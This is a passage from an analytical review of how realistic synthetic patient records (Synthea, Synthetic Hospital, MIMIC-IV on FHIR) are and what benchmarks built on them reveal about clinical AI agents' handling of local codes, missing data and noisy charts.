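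Synthea did badly on most of these measures, but MIMIC-III is a poor benchmark for it. Synthea simulates a general population, whereas MIMIC-III contains only intensive care patients, including newborns. Even the odds ratio of 36 may partly reflect this difference, since a general population includes many healthy young people with neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. Synthea also models the two diseases as parts of one metabolic syndrome, which may account for some of the rest.

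*Spot the difference* reports a good result for synthetic patients derived from real ones. When tested on real patients, a prediction model trained on synthetic patients had an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.887 for one trained on real patients. A model trained and tested on synthetic patients scored 0.885, but that figure alone would be weak evidence of realism, because an unrealistic dataset can still be internally consistent.

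These tests show whether synthetic data can replace real data in training. A simulated hospital instead uses synthetic charts to evaluate an existing agent, so a small loss of AUC doesn't establish that the agent would score the same on real charts.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Researchers often want one number for the difference between two whole distributions, such as the shares of all diagnoses that fall under each chapter of ICD-10. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If category *i* has share pᵢ in one dataset and qᵢ in the other, then

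JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Suppose that 60% of a real clinic's diagnoses are circulatory diseases and 40% are lung diseases, while a synthetic clinic has the reverse. Each category averages 50% across the two clinics. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029. The second sum has the same value by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.029.

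That looks tiny, although the more common kind of disease differs between the two clinics. Values from different papers may also not be comparable. The same example gives 0.020 with natural logarithms, and some software reports the square root, which would be 0.17.

### Ten physicians and ten charts

Park and colleagues tested whether doctors would believe individual charts, which none of these measures shows. They asked ten licensed physicians to label the same ten charts as real or synthetic, with each physician reading them in a different random order. Five charts came from Synthetic Hospital, the dataset the researchers had built from exam questions, and five came from real patients in MIMIC-IV. They matched each real patient with a synthetic one by sex, age, clinical area and length of chart.

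The real charts would have been easy to recognise in their original layout, so a program converted them to Synthetic Hospital's format, with the same types of section in the same order. It wrote out abbreviated laboratory results with full names, units and normal ranges, and cut radiology reports down to their conclusions. It moved the dates to between 2020 and 2024, and gave invented names to doctors whose names the database had masked.

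The program then removed any section that only one kind of chart could have. It cut social history from the synthetic charts, and demographics, assessment and plan from the real ones. It also dropped the last admissions from charts that were too long, but left the clinical sentences largely as the doctors had written them.

The physicians were right in 53 of 100 judgments (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%), which is consistent with guessing. They did about equally well on real charts (52%) and synthetic ones (54%). Seven of the ten thought that one synthetic chart was real. The best physician got nine charts right, but if ten people guess, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one of them does that well. The physicians agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, which suggests that they hadn't all noticed the same clue. Their confidence was a weak guide to their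 accuracy. Judgments made with 80% confidence were right 52% of the time, and those made with 100% confidence were right 70% of the time.

This is reasonable evidence that the ten charts, as shown, contained no giveaway that most doctors would spot. Park and colleagues go further in a heading, calling synthetic records "indistinguishable from real", but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. If physicians could really classify 60% of charts correctly, a test with 100 judgments would fail to detect that ability slightly more than half the time.

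To show that synthetic and real charts are equivalent, researchers would have to set in advance an acceptable range for how accurately people can tell them apart, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within it. With a range of 45% to 55%, they would need nearly 400 independent judgments, even if exactly half were right.

The 100 judgments weren't independent, because they covered only ten charts. The reported interval is about as wide as it would be for 100 unrelated judgments, so it barely accounts for the choice of charts. The five synthetic charts are also a very small sample of the dataset's 1,268 patients. Another patient in the dataset, number 1973, has a profile that lists an appendectomy before his perforated appendicitis. If his chart had replaced one of the five and all ten physicians had noticed the error, correct answers would have risen from 53 to about 58.

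The trimming was fair for a test of clinical content, but it meant the physicians never saw the real charts' assessment and plan, where a doctor explains what is wrong and what to do about it. The test therefore can't show whether the synthetic charts match real ones in their reasoning.

The synthetic notes still differed in style from the real ones. In the samples that Park and colleagues print, the real note has "No CP or SOB" (no chest pain or shortness of breath), while the synthetic note has full sentences such as "He denies any burning during urination". Readers might have learned to use such clues if they had first studied labelled examples, as a discriminator does.

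### Synthetic Hospital compared with Synthea

Separately, Park and colleagues generated 11,481 Massachusetts patients with Synthea 4.0.0, mapped their diagnoses to ICD-10 chapters, and compared each chapter's share of diagnoses with its share in Synthetic Hospital and in the exam questions Synthetic Hospital was based on.

| Comparison | JSD |
|---|---|
| Synthetic Hospital and its exam questions | 0.029 |
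| Synthetic Hospital and Synthea | 0.326 |
| Exam questions and Synthea | 0.436 |

The divergence of 0.029 shows that grouping the questions into patients didn't greatly change the mix of diseases. It doesn't measure how closely that mix matches reality, because the program built the patients from those same questions. If the questions contain far too much of some disease, the patients will too, and the divergence will still be low. The two clinics in the worked example happen to have the same divergence, so even the agreement between questions and patients is looser than it sounds. The largest change was in the chapter for social circumstances, check-ups and other factors that affect health, which grew from 2.9% of diagnoses in the questions to 9.3% in the patients.

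The comparison is also coarse. ICD-10 puts type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and thyroid disease in one chapter, so a dataset could have the wrong proportions of all three without changing the divergence.

The gap with Synthea doesn't measure distance from reality either, because Synthea's patients are synthetic too. The same chapter of health factors accounts for 56.8% of Synthea's diagnoses and about two fifths of the divergence between the two datasets. A likely reason is that Synthea records social circumstances as conditions. According to a reply to mobashshir005 in *Generate data with Valid Medical Conditions*, a discussion on the project's page, these come from a simulated questionnaire. Without that chapter, and with the others rescaled, the divergence calculated from the published percentages is about 0.22 instead of 0.33.

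Park and colleagues also checked ten pairs of diseases that doctors expect to find together. All ten had odds ratios above 4, including 14.3 for type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease and 16.0 for atrial fibrillation and stroke. The paired diseases therefore occur together more often than chance, as expected, but the researchers give no figures from real patients to show whether the associations are the right size. Some of the association may come from how the program assembles patients. A patient with eight visits gets more diagnoses than a patient with two, and this alone tends to make chronic diseases appear together.

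### Synthea and real quality measures

Synthea aims to match a population, so comparing it with public statistics is fair. The best-known validation is a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who led the benchmark of seven generators). It used 1.2 million simulated Massachusetts residents and four clinical quality measures, which US health programmes use to judge hospitals and insurers.

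| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 50–75 with up-to-date bowel cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), strict definition | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, counting any admission of a patient with COPD | 4.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% | 2.8% |
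| Patients with hypertension whose blood pressure is under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% | 69.7% |

These Synthea figures come from the study's results table. The abstract gives different figures, 63% for screening and 5.7% for the broader COPD measure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both pairs lead to the same conclusion.

The simulated screening rate was close to the national rate, but treatment outcomes did not resemble real ones. None of the 207 simulated joint replacements led to complications. At the Massachusetts rate, about six would have, and the probability of seeing none by chance is about 1 in 400. The population's age and sex were realistic, as was the share of adults with high blood pressure (31%, compared with 33% nationally). However, 62.6% of simulated adults were obese, compared with 23.3% of real adults.

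Chen and colleagues blame these gaps largely on Synthea's assumption that care follows the guidelines. Of the eight complications in the joint replacement measure, Synthea also had a code only for pneumonia. They suggest that patients who became obese may never have lost weight again, which would have made obesity more and more common.

A single rule caused the blood pressure problem. Li (2019), in *Issues With Synthea Generated Patient Data for Use in Clinical Quality Measure*, found that once a patient was diagnosed with hypertension, the module produced only readings of 140/90 or higher, even after treatment. Li also found that Synthea used the general SNOMED CT code for hypertensive disorder, but the official measure accepts only more specific codes, such as the one for essential hypertension. Software that followed the measure exactly would therefore have found no eligible patients.

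### Changes and checks since 2019

Synthea's release notes list an updated hypertension module and a new sepsis module in version 2.7.0, and a reworked metabolic syndrome module in 3.1.0. Treatment can now lower blood pressure. In *Info about medications*, a discussion on the project's page, a user reports that readings return to normal after the first prescription, and a reply confirms that the program takes a patient's current drugs into account. Most other drugs still have no effect unless a module's author has written one in. For example, none of the drugs in the Alzheimer's module improves a patient's memory scores. Version 3.2.0 added separate modules for maintenance and emergency inhalers, which should make asthma prescriptions more varied.

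*Evaluating Synthea* (Wagner and Blacketer, 2024) compared 1.16 million simulated Californians from Synthea 2.7 with public statistics. It used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by their typical spread, and counted anything below 8% as very close.

| Comparison with California | Average standardised difference |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.9% |
| Coronary heart disease, by county | 3.6% |
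| Hypertension, by county | 8.9% |
| Hospital admissions, excluding 2020 | 9.2% |
| Hospital admissions in 2020 | 33.6% |
| Share of White residents | 34.1% |

Synthea underestimated both diseases. This measure can also make large relative gaps look small for uncommon conditions. If 6% of real people and 5.2% of synthetic people have a disease, the usual formula gives a difference of about 3.5%, which Wagner and Blacketer would call very close, although the synthetic population has 13% fewer cases. The changes to blood pressure have presumably raised the old rate of 0%, but they didn't repeat the four quality measures, so we can't tell by how much, or whether surgical complications now occur.

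Checks of single diseases give mixed results. *Generation of a Realistic Synthetic Laryngeal Cancer Cohort for AI Applications* describes a Synthea module for Germany. Among the simulated men, 76.4 per 100,000 had been diagnosed within 25 years, which is within the German registry's range of 69 to 77. But the number of new cases per year was still 22.3% too low in the last five simulated years, when it was closest to the real figure. Appenzeller and colleagues ran their glioblastoma module with Synthea's default US population, so it produced a population that was 52% male, compared with 60% of the registry patients.

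Kramer and colleagues, who develop Synthea, say a full check would cover disease rates in different groups, the share of patients who receive each treatment, and rates of remission, relapse and death. They left this check out of their tests of AI-written modules because each round would have required a new, large population. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* notes that an early comparison by Synthea's developers had found errors in the age at which patients develop type 2 diabetes, its rates by race, the diseases that accompany it, and survival.

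### Does a test set need realistic prevalence?

Park and colleagues argue that a test for AI needs plausible individual cases, but that the whole set need not match a real population. The best argument for this view is that a realistic sample of a few hundred patients would contain many routine visits and hardly any of the rare emergencies in which a mistake could kill someone. In the German population, only about one patient in 1,500 had laryngeal cancer, so a tester who wanted 100 such patients would have to generate roughly 150,000. Exam questions offer far more variety per chart, though Park and colleagues concede that the questions may under-represent rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

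The argument for realistic prevalence is that an agent's overall score is an average, so it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose one agent handles 90% of routine cases correctly but only 50% of rare ones, while another handles 80% of both. On a test with equal numbers of routine and rare cases, the first scores 70% and the second 80%. In a hospital where 95% of cases are routine, the first would score 88% and the second would still score 80%. A hospital that relied on the test would choose the second agent, which would make more mistakes there, though it might still prefer that agent if the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

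The share of alarms that are false depends even more on prevalence. Suppose an agent detects 90% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. If half the patients in a test have sepsis, about 95% of its alarms are correct. On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, only about 15% are correct, and nurses may start to ignore the alarms.

*Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) argues instead that testers should deliberately vary prevalence to see whether a model still works. The paper notes that Synthea wasn't designed for this, since its modules are meant to produce plausible histories and give testers little direct control over statistical relationships.

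How realistic a dataset must be therefore depends on what a tester wants to conclude from it. *Synthetic data in health care* (Gonzales, Guruswamy and Smith, 2023) describes a similar scale from the UK's Office for National Statistics. At the low end, a dataset copies only the structure of the real data and suits basic code tests. At the high end, a replica preserves the relationships between variables and can stand in for the real data, but it poses a greater risk to privacy. A tester needs plausible charts to check whether an agent can find Ruth's last HbA1c result and order a new test. How often each kind of chart occurs hardly matters for that check, but it must be realistic to support a claim about the number of errors per 1,000 patients.

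The test set doesn't have to match those frequencies. If a tester reports results separately for each kind of case, a hospital can weight them by how often it sees each kind. In the example with two agents, this would turn the first agent's 70% back into 88%. The same method works for false alarms if results are reported separately for patients with and without the disease. But the cases within each group must resemble the hospital's own, and a group with only three or four cases gives an unreliable score however the hospital weights it. Weighting also can't make up for diseases that the test leaves out, such as hyperthyroidism in a Synthea population generated without a module for it.

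## What do hospital records contain that synthetic ones lack?

In a hospital, many people and several computer systems add to the same chart over the years. They write one drug's name in two ways, leave fields blank and copy old notes into new ones. One program writes every Synthea chart, using codes that the module authors chose in advance. A hospital can reweight a test's results to match its own mix of patients, but that can't add problems that none of the test's charts contain.

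MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, has many of these problems. In *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*, Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) describe converting the records of its 315,460 patients into 584 million FHIR resources. They wanted to reproduce the source faithfully, so they didn't clean the data or translate the hospital's codes into standard ones. Every resource passed validation, but the validation used profiles that the team wrote for this database, with value sets made up largely of the hospital's own terms.

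### Codes that stayed local

In this format, the coded part of Ruth Calder's HbA1c result would read:

```json
"code": {
  "coding": [{
    "system": "http://mimic.mit.edu/fhir/mimic/CodeSystem/mimic-d-labitems",
    "code": "50852",
    "display": "% Hemoglobin A1c"
  }]
}
```

The number 50852 is the hospital's own. An agent that searches for LOINC 4548-4 gets an empty Bundle. Bennett, Wiedekopf and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*, the documentation for version 2.1 of the dataset, confirm that they used no LOINC codes for laboratory tests. Other kinds of data vary:

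| Data | Codes in the converted records | Result of a search by standard code |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The hospital's item numbers | Nothing by LOINC |
| Intensive care measurements | The hospital's item numbers | Nothing by LOINC |
| Emergency department vital signs | LOINC | Emergency readings only |
| Diagnoses | ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, under the database's own system address | Nothing, if the search names the official system |
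| Drugs | Drug names, hospital drug codes, NDC and others | Nothing by RxNorm |

The MIMIC implementation guide lists 2,982 local codes for intensive care measurements alone. Diagnoses have their own system address because, according to the guide, the ICD lists available in FHIR held only some of the hospital's codes, and the hospital had used others that are now obsolete. An agent also needs both ICD-9 and ICD-10-CM codes. Type 2 diabetes, for example, is E11 in ICD-10-CM but falls under 250 in ICD-9, which US hospitals used until October 2015.

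*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with 2,931 questions on the 100-patient sample of this database. One question was when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for LOINC 9279-1, found nothing and reported that there was no such observation. The server did hold a reading of 21, taken at 2 a.m., but under the local code 220210.

For other patients, the same search could return a partial list, because the MIMIC guide includes 9279-1 among its codes for emergency vital signs. If a patient has two readings from the emergency department and forty from intensive care, the agent would receive only the two. It would have no sign that the other forty exist, whereas an empty reply might at least prompt it to try again.

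Most of the laboratory tests in MIMIC have a LOINC code, according to its documentation page *d_labitems*, but the maintainers now keep those codes in a separate repository. A test designer can therefore decide whether to give the agent the mapping, and that decision changes what the test measures. The mapping may also need checking. In Glama's *D LABITEMS*, a copy of the table from an older release, "% Hemoglobin A1c" and "Absolute A1c" both have the code 4548-4, although the second name suggests an amount, not a percentage. An agent that relied on this mapping could mix values that aren't comparable.

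The converted database probably overstates the problem for a US hospital that exchanges records through US Core. US Core calls for LOINC codes on laboratory results, so such a hospital has to map its common tests before an agent sees them. Synthea data understates the problem because every test has a standard code from the start.

### Odd units and drug names

Someone at the hospital recorded a dose of total parenteral nutrition (TPN), or feeding through a vein, in bags. The unit "TPN Bag" caused a validation error, which version 2.1 of the dataset fixed by adding the unit to the database's own list. The record now passes validation, but software still can't convert the dose to millilitres. Even ordinary units come from this local list. In the MIMIC guide's sample bilirubin result, the unit is mg/dL, but the unit's system address isn't the one for UCUM.

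Results from different laboratories can also disagree for technical reasons. LOINC describes three protocols for measuring HbA1c, including one used in Japan and parts of Spain, and each gives a different number for the same blood. If a hospital filed results from all three under one local name, Ruth's blood sugar would appear to change whenever her tests moved to a laboratory that used a different protocol.

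Drug names vary too. The database contains both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam", where the capitals help staff tell the drug from others with similar names. A program that compares names letter by letter would treat these as two drugs. For some questions, Lee and colleagues told the agent to allow for differences in capitals and spacing, a hint it might not get in a hospital.

Ruth's metformin order contains the drug's code and name, but FHIR also allows an order to instead put these in a separate Medication resource and refer to it. When Lee and colleagues asked how many times doctors had prescribed famotidine during a patient's last hospital visit, the agent retrieved all 77 of the patient's orders and searched them for the name. The orders contained only references, so the agent answered zero when the correct answer was one.

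### Fields that nobody could fill

FHIR requires a status for many resources, and Bennett and colleagues entered "unknown" when the hospital's tables didn't have one. If Ruth's metformin order had this status, an agent that kept only active orders would leave it out. An agent that ignored status would include it, but might also include cancelled orders.

The converted diagnoses lack a verification status, the field that shows whether a diagnosis is confirmed, provisional or refuted. Cuturrufo and colleagues therefore asked no diagnosis questions in their test on 74 of these patients, although they had asked such questions about their Synthea patients.

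Some gaps depend on where and when a patient received care. The database can show that a drug was ordered, dispensed and given to the patient, but departments adopted electronic records at different times. If Ruth had been in hospital and her chart contained a metformin order but no administration record, she may never have taken the drug, or her ward may still have recorded doses on paper.

FHIR has codes for why a value is missing, such as when a patient declined to answer or nobody performed the test. According to the MIMIC guide, the code in the emergency data is always "unknown". Other fields hold estimates. The team calculated birth dates from patients' ages, and took sex at birth from a general gender column because the source had no separate record of it.

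Sometimes a search should find nothing. When Lee and colleagues ran the database queries behind their questions on the raw data, about 24% correctly returned nothing. They kept these questions because they are realistic, but if an agent searches with the wrong codes and always reports that it found nothing, a grader may still mark many of its answers to them correct.

### Duplicates, contradictions and stale entries

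A patient who arrives through the emergency department and later moves to intensive care can have three Encounter resources for one illness: the emergency visit, the hospital admission and the intensive care stay. References link them, but an agent that counts Encounters would report three visits. Lee and colleagues found that agents often made this mistake.

The emergency department also had its own system, which wasn't connected to the main hospital record. Bennett and colleagues had trouble combining the two because their data overlapped and sometimes conflicted. They don't report how often the data conflicted. An emergency nurse might record that Ruth takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, while her active order is for 500 mg. The nurse's MedicationStatement and the order's MedicationRequest would both be valid FHIR. A careful agent would report both doses, because another doctor may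 have raised the dose or the nurse may have misheard Ruth.

Doctors keep a problem list of each patient's current conditions, but it can become outdated because someone has to close old entries. If Ruth had pneumonia in 2019 and nobody marked it as resolved, the Condition would still be "active" in 2023, and an agent might report that she has pneumonia now. In Synthea, a module can end the disease automatically. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated and inconsistent copied information among the known faults of hospital records, but gives no rates. A rate for stale problem lists would be hard to get from the Boston data, because its diagnoses come mainly from bills for particular stays.

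### Copied notes and facts in free text

Hospital notes contain a lot of copied text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Clinicians had copied about as much from their own notes as from other people's.

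*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that the median share of redundant text in outpatient notes at one academic medical centre rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text, while 55.9% came from templates and 14.7% was copied.

Suppose a doctor writes "HbA1c 7.9%, continue metformin" after Ruth's visit in September 2022, and the same words appear in a note from October 2023. An agent that dates the result by the newer note would wrongly decide that Ruth doesn't need another test yet, when her only result is more than a year old. An agent could also mistake five copies of one statement for five independent pieces of evidence.

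Some facts in hospital records appear only in text. Bennett and colleagues didn't convert the hospital's clinical notes, so agents using this dataset never have to search them, but even the structured data contains some free text. A microbiology test that grows an organism usually refers to a separate Observation that names it, but for a significant number of tests the result is only in a comment. Bennett and colleagues list 2.3 million tests and about 305,000 organism records, each belonging to one test, so at least 86% of tests have no organism record. Many of those tests are presumably negative, but an agent that assumes they all are would miss any positive result recorded only in a comment.

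### Why random deletion doesn't imitate missing data

Deleting results at random from synthetic charts can reproduce the amount of missing data in hospital records but not its pattern, because doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients look very ill. Lactate, measured with a blood test, is often high in severe illness. If everyone were tested, it would be high in 60% of the very ill patients and 10% of the others. The doctors test 90 patients from each group. A synthetic dataset instead gives all 1,000 patients a result, and the person testing with it deletes 820 results at random.

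| | Doctors choose | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 180 | 180 |
| Very ill patients among them | 90 (50%) | 18 (10%) |
| High results | 63 (35%) | 27 (15%) |
| Very ill patients among the 820 without a result | 10 (1.2%) | 82 (10%) |

The hospital and synthetic datasets both lack 82% of the results. In the hospital, doctors choose which patients to test, so a missing test is evidence that the patient looked well. Deleting synthetic results at random removes that evidence. An agent that treated a missing lactate test as somewhat reassuring would be right in the hospital but would overlook 82 very ill patients in the synthetic data.

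Real records also contain more data for sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A tester who selects only real charts with plenty of data will therefore get unusually ill patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that testing also becomes more frequent as cancer gets worse.

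Hospital staff usually take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour may mean that someone was concerned about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time when staff order a test can predict death better than the test's result. The same review describes a daily pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed the pattern to the body clock, but later work showed that part of it arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

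To imitate this, a generator has to make the chance of a test depend on how ill the patient seems at that moment. Synthea could do this because its modules can branch on a patient's actual condition, but module authors would need to know how often doctors order each test at each level of illness.

### Oracle's care-gap benchmark

A care gap is recommended care a patient hasn't had, such as an overdue HbA1c test. In *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, Oracle researchers Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark for agents that explain care gaps and write reminders to patients. The benchmark's patients came from Synthea, and staff acting as clinicians then entered orders and nursing notes for them in a demonstration record system. Oracle's software processed the resulting records the same way it processes client data.

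Each row of the benchmark pairs a patient with a measure, such as an annual HbA1c test. The researchers call a row "actionable" if it records whether the patient has met the measure. Most rows instead have the value "MISSING_DATA".

The team made three new versions. Refinement-A filled in some of the missing rows, added dates and supporting results, and reworded the descriptions of the measures. Refinement-B kept those changes and reworded 16 descriptions so that the software would produce more recommendations. Dense Control, which was deliberately unrealistic, filled in many more rows but kept the original, repetitive descriptions. The researchers also had summary statistics from a reference cohort of operational records.

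| Version | Missingness | Actionable rows | Patients with no actionable row | Descriptions starting with one of the three commonest words | Average distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.44% | 12.75% | 38.94% | 100% | 9.70 |
| Refinement-A | 72.19% | 20.10% | 3.11% | 55.56% | 30.69 |
| Refinement-B | 72.19% | 20.10% | 3.11% | 55.56% | 30.69 |
| Dense Control | 59.40% | 33.36% | 0.04% | 100% | Not reported |
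| Reference cohort | 67.01% | 29.94% | 30.45% | 100% | 0 |

Oracle already had checks on whether a dataset was useful for one of its tasks, with a pass mark of 0.90. All four versions passed. The original's lowest score was 0.925 and Dense Control's was 0.917, so passing is poor evidence that a dataset is realistic.

A second set of checks, for date errors and harmful invented facts in the explanations of care gaps, did find differences between the versions. In the original, 6 of 23 rows failed, compared with 7 of 22 in Refinement-A, 10 of 22 in Refinement-B and 13 of 21 in Dense Control. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the revisions made the explanations more accurate.

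The revisions improved the researchers' own measures of realism but moved the data further from the reference cohort, and the table suggests why. Missingness and the share of actionable rows moved closer to the reference, but the revisions nearly eliminated patients with no actionable row, who make up almost a third of the reference cohort. The repetitive descriptions, which the researchers treat as a defect, are equally common in the reference cohort. Bazgir and colleagues conclude that internal realism and closeness to a source are separate goals. A simpler reading is that some of their changes made the benchmark richer but not more realistic.

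The revisions also share a weakness with random deletion, because they did not depend on how ill the patient was. The program chose which rows to fill according to the measure and a fixed number computed from the patient's identifier. It used a similar number to decide whether the patient had met the measure.

This can produce contradictions. In one of the team's examples, the revised row contains an HbA1c result of 7.2% from 11 March 2026, but it also gives the last completed test as 11 March 2025 and marks the annual test as not done. The 2026 result appears to meet the annual requirement, yet the message to the patient still suggests scheduling a test.

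Personal details were also far less complete in the real records. In the reference cohort, race was unknown for 64.73% of records and language for 63.53%, and software could read an age in only 88.16%. Bazgir and colleagues describe the synthetic benchmark as much cleaner, but don't give matching figures. An agent writing a reminder in the patient's own language could usually look the language up on the benchmark, but in the reference cohort it would have to ask in most cases.

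### What noise does to agents

Qiao and colleagues tested agents on questions that the record can't support. Their test uses the MIMIC-IV database directly, through SQL and Python, and doesn't involve FHIR. They wrote 5,486 pairs of questions and used 1,008 for testing. Each pair has a "Clean" question with an answer in the database and a "Noise" question that differs in one condition and has no supported answer. The agent should answer the first and decline the second, citing evidence that it found.

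They created three types of noise. At the record level, the question is about a record that doesn't exist, such as a test the patient never had. At the value level, the record exists, but a field is empty or contradicts the question. At the query level, all the records exist but aren't related in the way the question implies. One example is a question about the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded 6.0. The patient received 10 units at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. An agent that answers "10 units" is reporting a real dose that was given before the high result, not after it.

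| Model | Clean questions | Noise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% |

Gemini and Kimi scored almost the same on Clean questions but 21 points apart on Noise questions, so a test with only answerable questions would have missed the difference. That gap matters more than the exact scores, because newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested. Every model did worst on query-level noise. GPT-5.4 handled 43.2% of those questions correctly, compared with 58.3% at the record level and 65.8% at the value level.

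Part of the gap may come from the scoring. On a Noise question, the agent has to decline to answer and retrieve evidence that shows why. GPT-4.1 declined 80.6% of Noise questions, but only 35.3% of those refusals had adequate evidence, so it scored 28.5%. This rule prevents an agent from doing well by refusing everything, but a correct refusal without adequate evidence also counts as a failure. Another language model, GPT-5.2, did the grading.

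Telling the agents to check their evidence changed these seven models' Noise scores by between −0.5 and +6.1 points. Training helped much more. Training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on other pairs from the same collection raised its score from 12.1% to 70.4% on Clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on Noise questions. Its Noise score after training was higher than that of any untrained model in the table.

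In this study, "noise" means false assumptions in the question. Qiao and colleagues left the database unchanged, so the Clean questions ran on the same imperfect hospital data. The drop from 62.2% to 37.9% therefore measures how agents handle false assumptions, not how much local codes, duplicate entries or copied notes reduce their scores. To measure that, a tester would have to keep the question fixed and alter the chart, for example by replacing Ruth's LOINC codes with hospital numbers. Cuturrufo and colleagues do alter the chart, by changing status fields and adding records, but this changes the evidence for an answer rather than the coding.

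## What do tests on synthetic records show about agents?

Constructed records let a tester change one fact in a chart and see whether the agent's answer changes as it should. Cuturrufo and colleagues at Oracle built their PatientFlowSynth benchmark from such edits. They made 32 versions of each of 225 Synthea patients' charts and based 18,000 tasks on them.

In each task, the agent searches one chart with read-only tools. It then labels one or two claims about the patient and cites the IDs of the records that justify its labels. The tasks come from only 18 templates and use 22 clinical codes, so they vary much less than you might expect from their number.

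### One vaccine in four charts

Suppose the claim is that Ruth Calder received a flu vaccine at her most recent completed clinic visit. The agent has to find the visit, Encounter/2001, and then look for vaccination records linked to it, which FHIR calls Immunization resources. The right label depends on what it finds:

| Flu vaccination records linked to the visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Immunization/7001, status "completed" | Supported |
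| Immunization/7001, status "not-done" | Refuted |
| None | Insufficient evidence |
| Immunization/7001, "completed", and Immunization/7002, "not-done" | Conflicting evidence |

A missing record doesn't refute the claim, because a nurse may have given the vaccine without recording it. In the chart with two records, both would have the same identifier to show that they describe a single vaccination. Two clinicians reviewed ten scenarios for the researchers and disagreed on only one, about whether a completed record and a not-done record conflict.

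The main score, strict success, requires the agent to get every label right, and its citations must exactly match an accepted set of records that it retrieved during the task. For most claims, one of its searches must also have returned every relevant record in a single response. In Ruth's "supported" chart, an agent that cites the vaccination but not the visit fails, even though its label is correct.

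An agent can get a low strict score even when most of its answers are right. The two clinicians who labelled 24 of the edited charts mostly agreed with the reference answers, but neither ever included the visit when selecting the records behind each label, so both would have failed the citation rule all 24 times. The scoring also rejects some searches that are as good as the expected one. When Cuturrufo and colleagues accepted equivalent searches, 1,301 failures became successes.

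### Telling the agent what "finished" means

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did 3,600 tasks twice, once with a single hint and once without it. Both versions of the instructions referred to a "completed" visit, but one added that FHIR records a completed visit with the status "finished". The chart, tools and correct answer were the same both times.

| Measure | Without the hint | With the hint |
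|---|---|---|
| Every label right | 61.5% | 73.0% |
| Citations sufficient for the correct answer | 68.2% | 93.8% |
| Strict success | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| Right label when the answer was "insufficient evidence" | 49.2% | 29.3% |

The hint raised strict success by 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 12.8), but the agent became much worse at identifying charts that didn't contain enough evidence.

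The likely reason is that many of the earlier correct labels were accidents. An agent that searches for visits with the status "completed" gets an empty Bundle. Without a visit, it finds no vaccination record either, and answers "insufficient evidence". It would give this answer for all four of Ruth's charts, so it is right only by accident about the one with no vaccination record, and wrong about the other three.

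The published counts make it possible to see how often this happened. In 900 tasks, the reference answer to the main claim was "insufficient evidence":

| | Tasks | Right labels without the hint | Right labels with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent found the visit only with the hint | 239 | 235 | 65 |
| Agent found the visit both times | 661 | 208 | 199 |
| Total | 900 | 443 | 264 |

When the agent couldn't find the visit, it was right 98% of the time. When it could, it was right about 30% of the time, with or without the hint. These groups weren't assigned at random, so the comparison can't prove that finding the visit caused the drop. Still, 30% seems a fairer estimate than 49% of how well this agent recognises missing evidence. A tester who looked only at the labels in these 900 tasks would have concluded that the hint did harm.

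In most of the new errors, the agent wrongly labelled a claim "supported". Some of these errors may reflect rules it had no way of knowing. For example, PatientFlowSynth treats a laboratory result marked "final" as insufficient if it has no value, and a diagnosis as insufficient if nobody has confirmed or refuted it. In a separate test on 48 synthetic patients, the researchers gave Luna and a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, complete search results and the full set of rules, and both got all 384 of their labels right.

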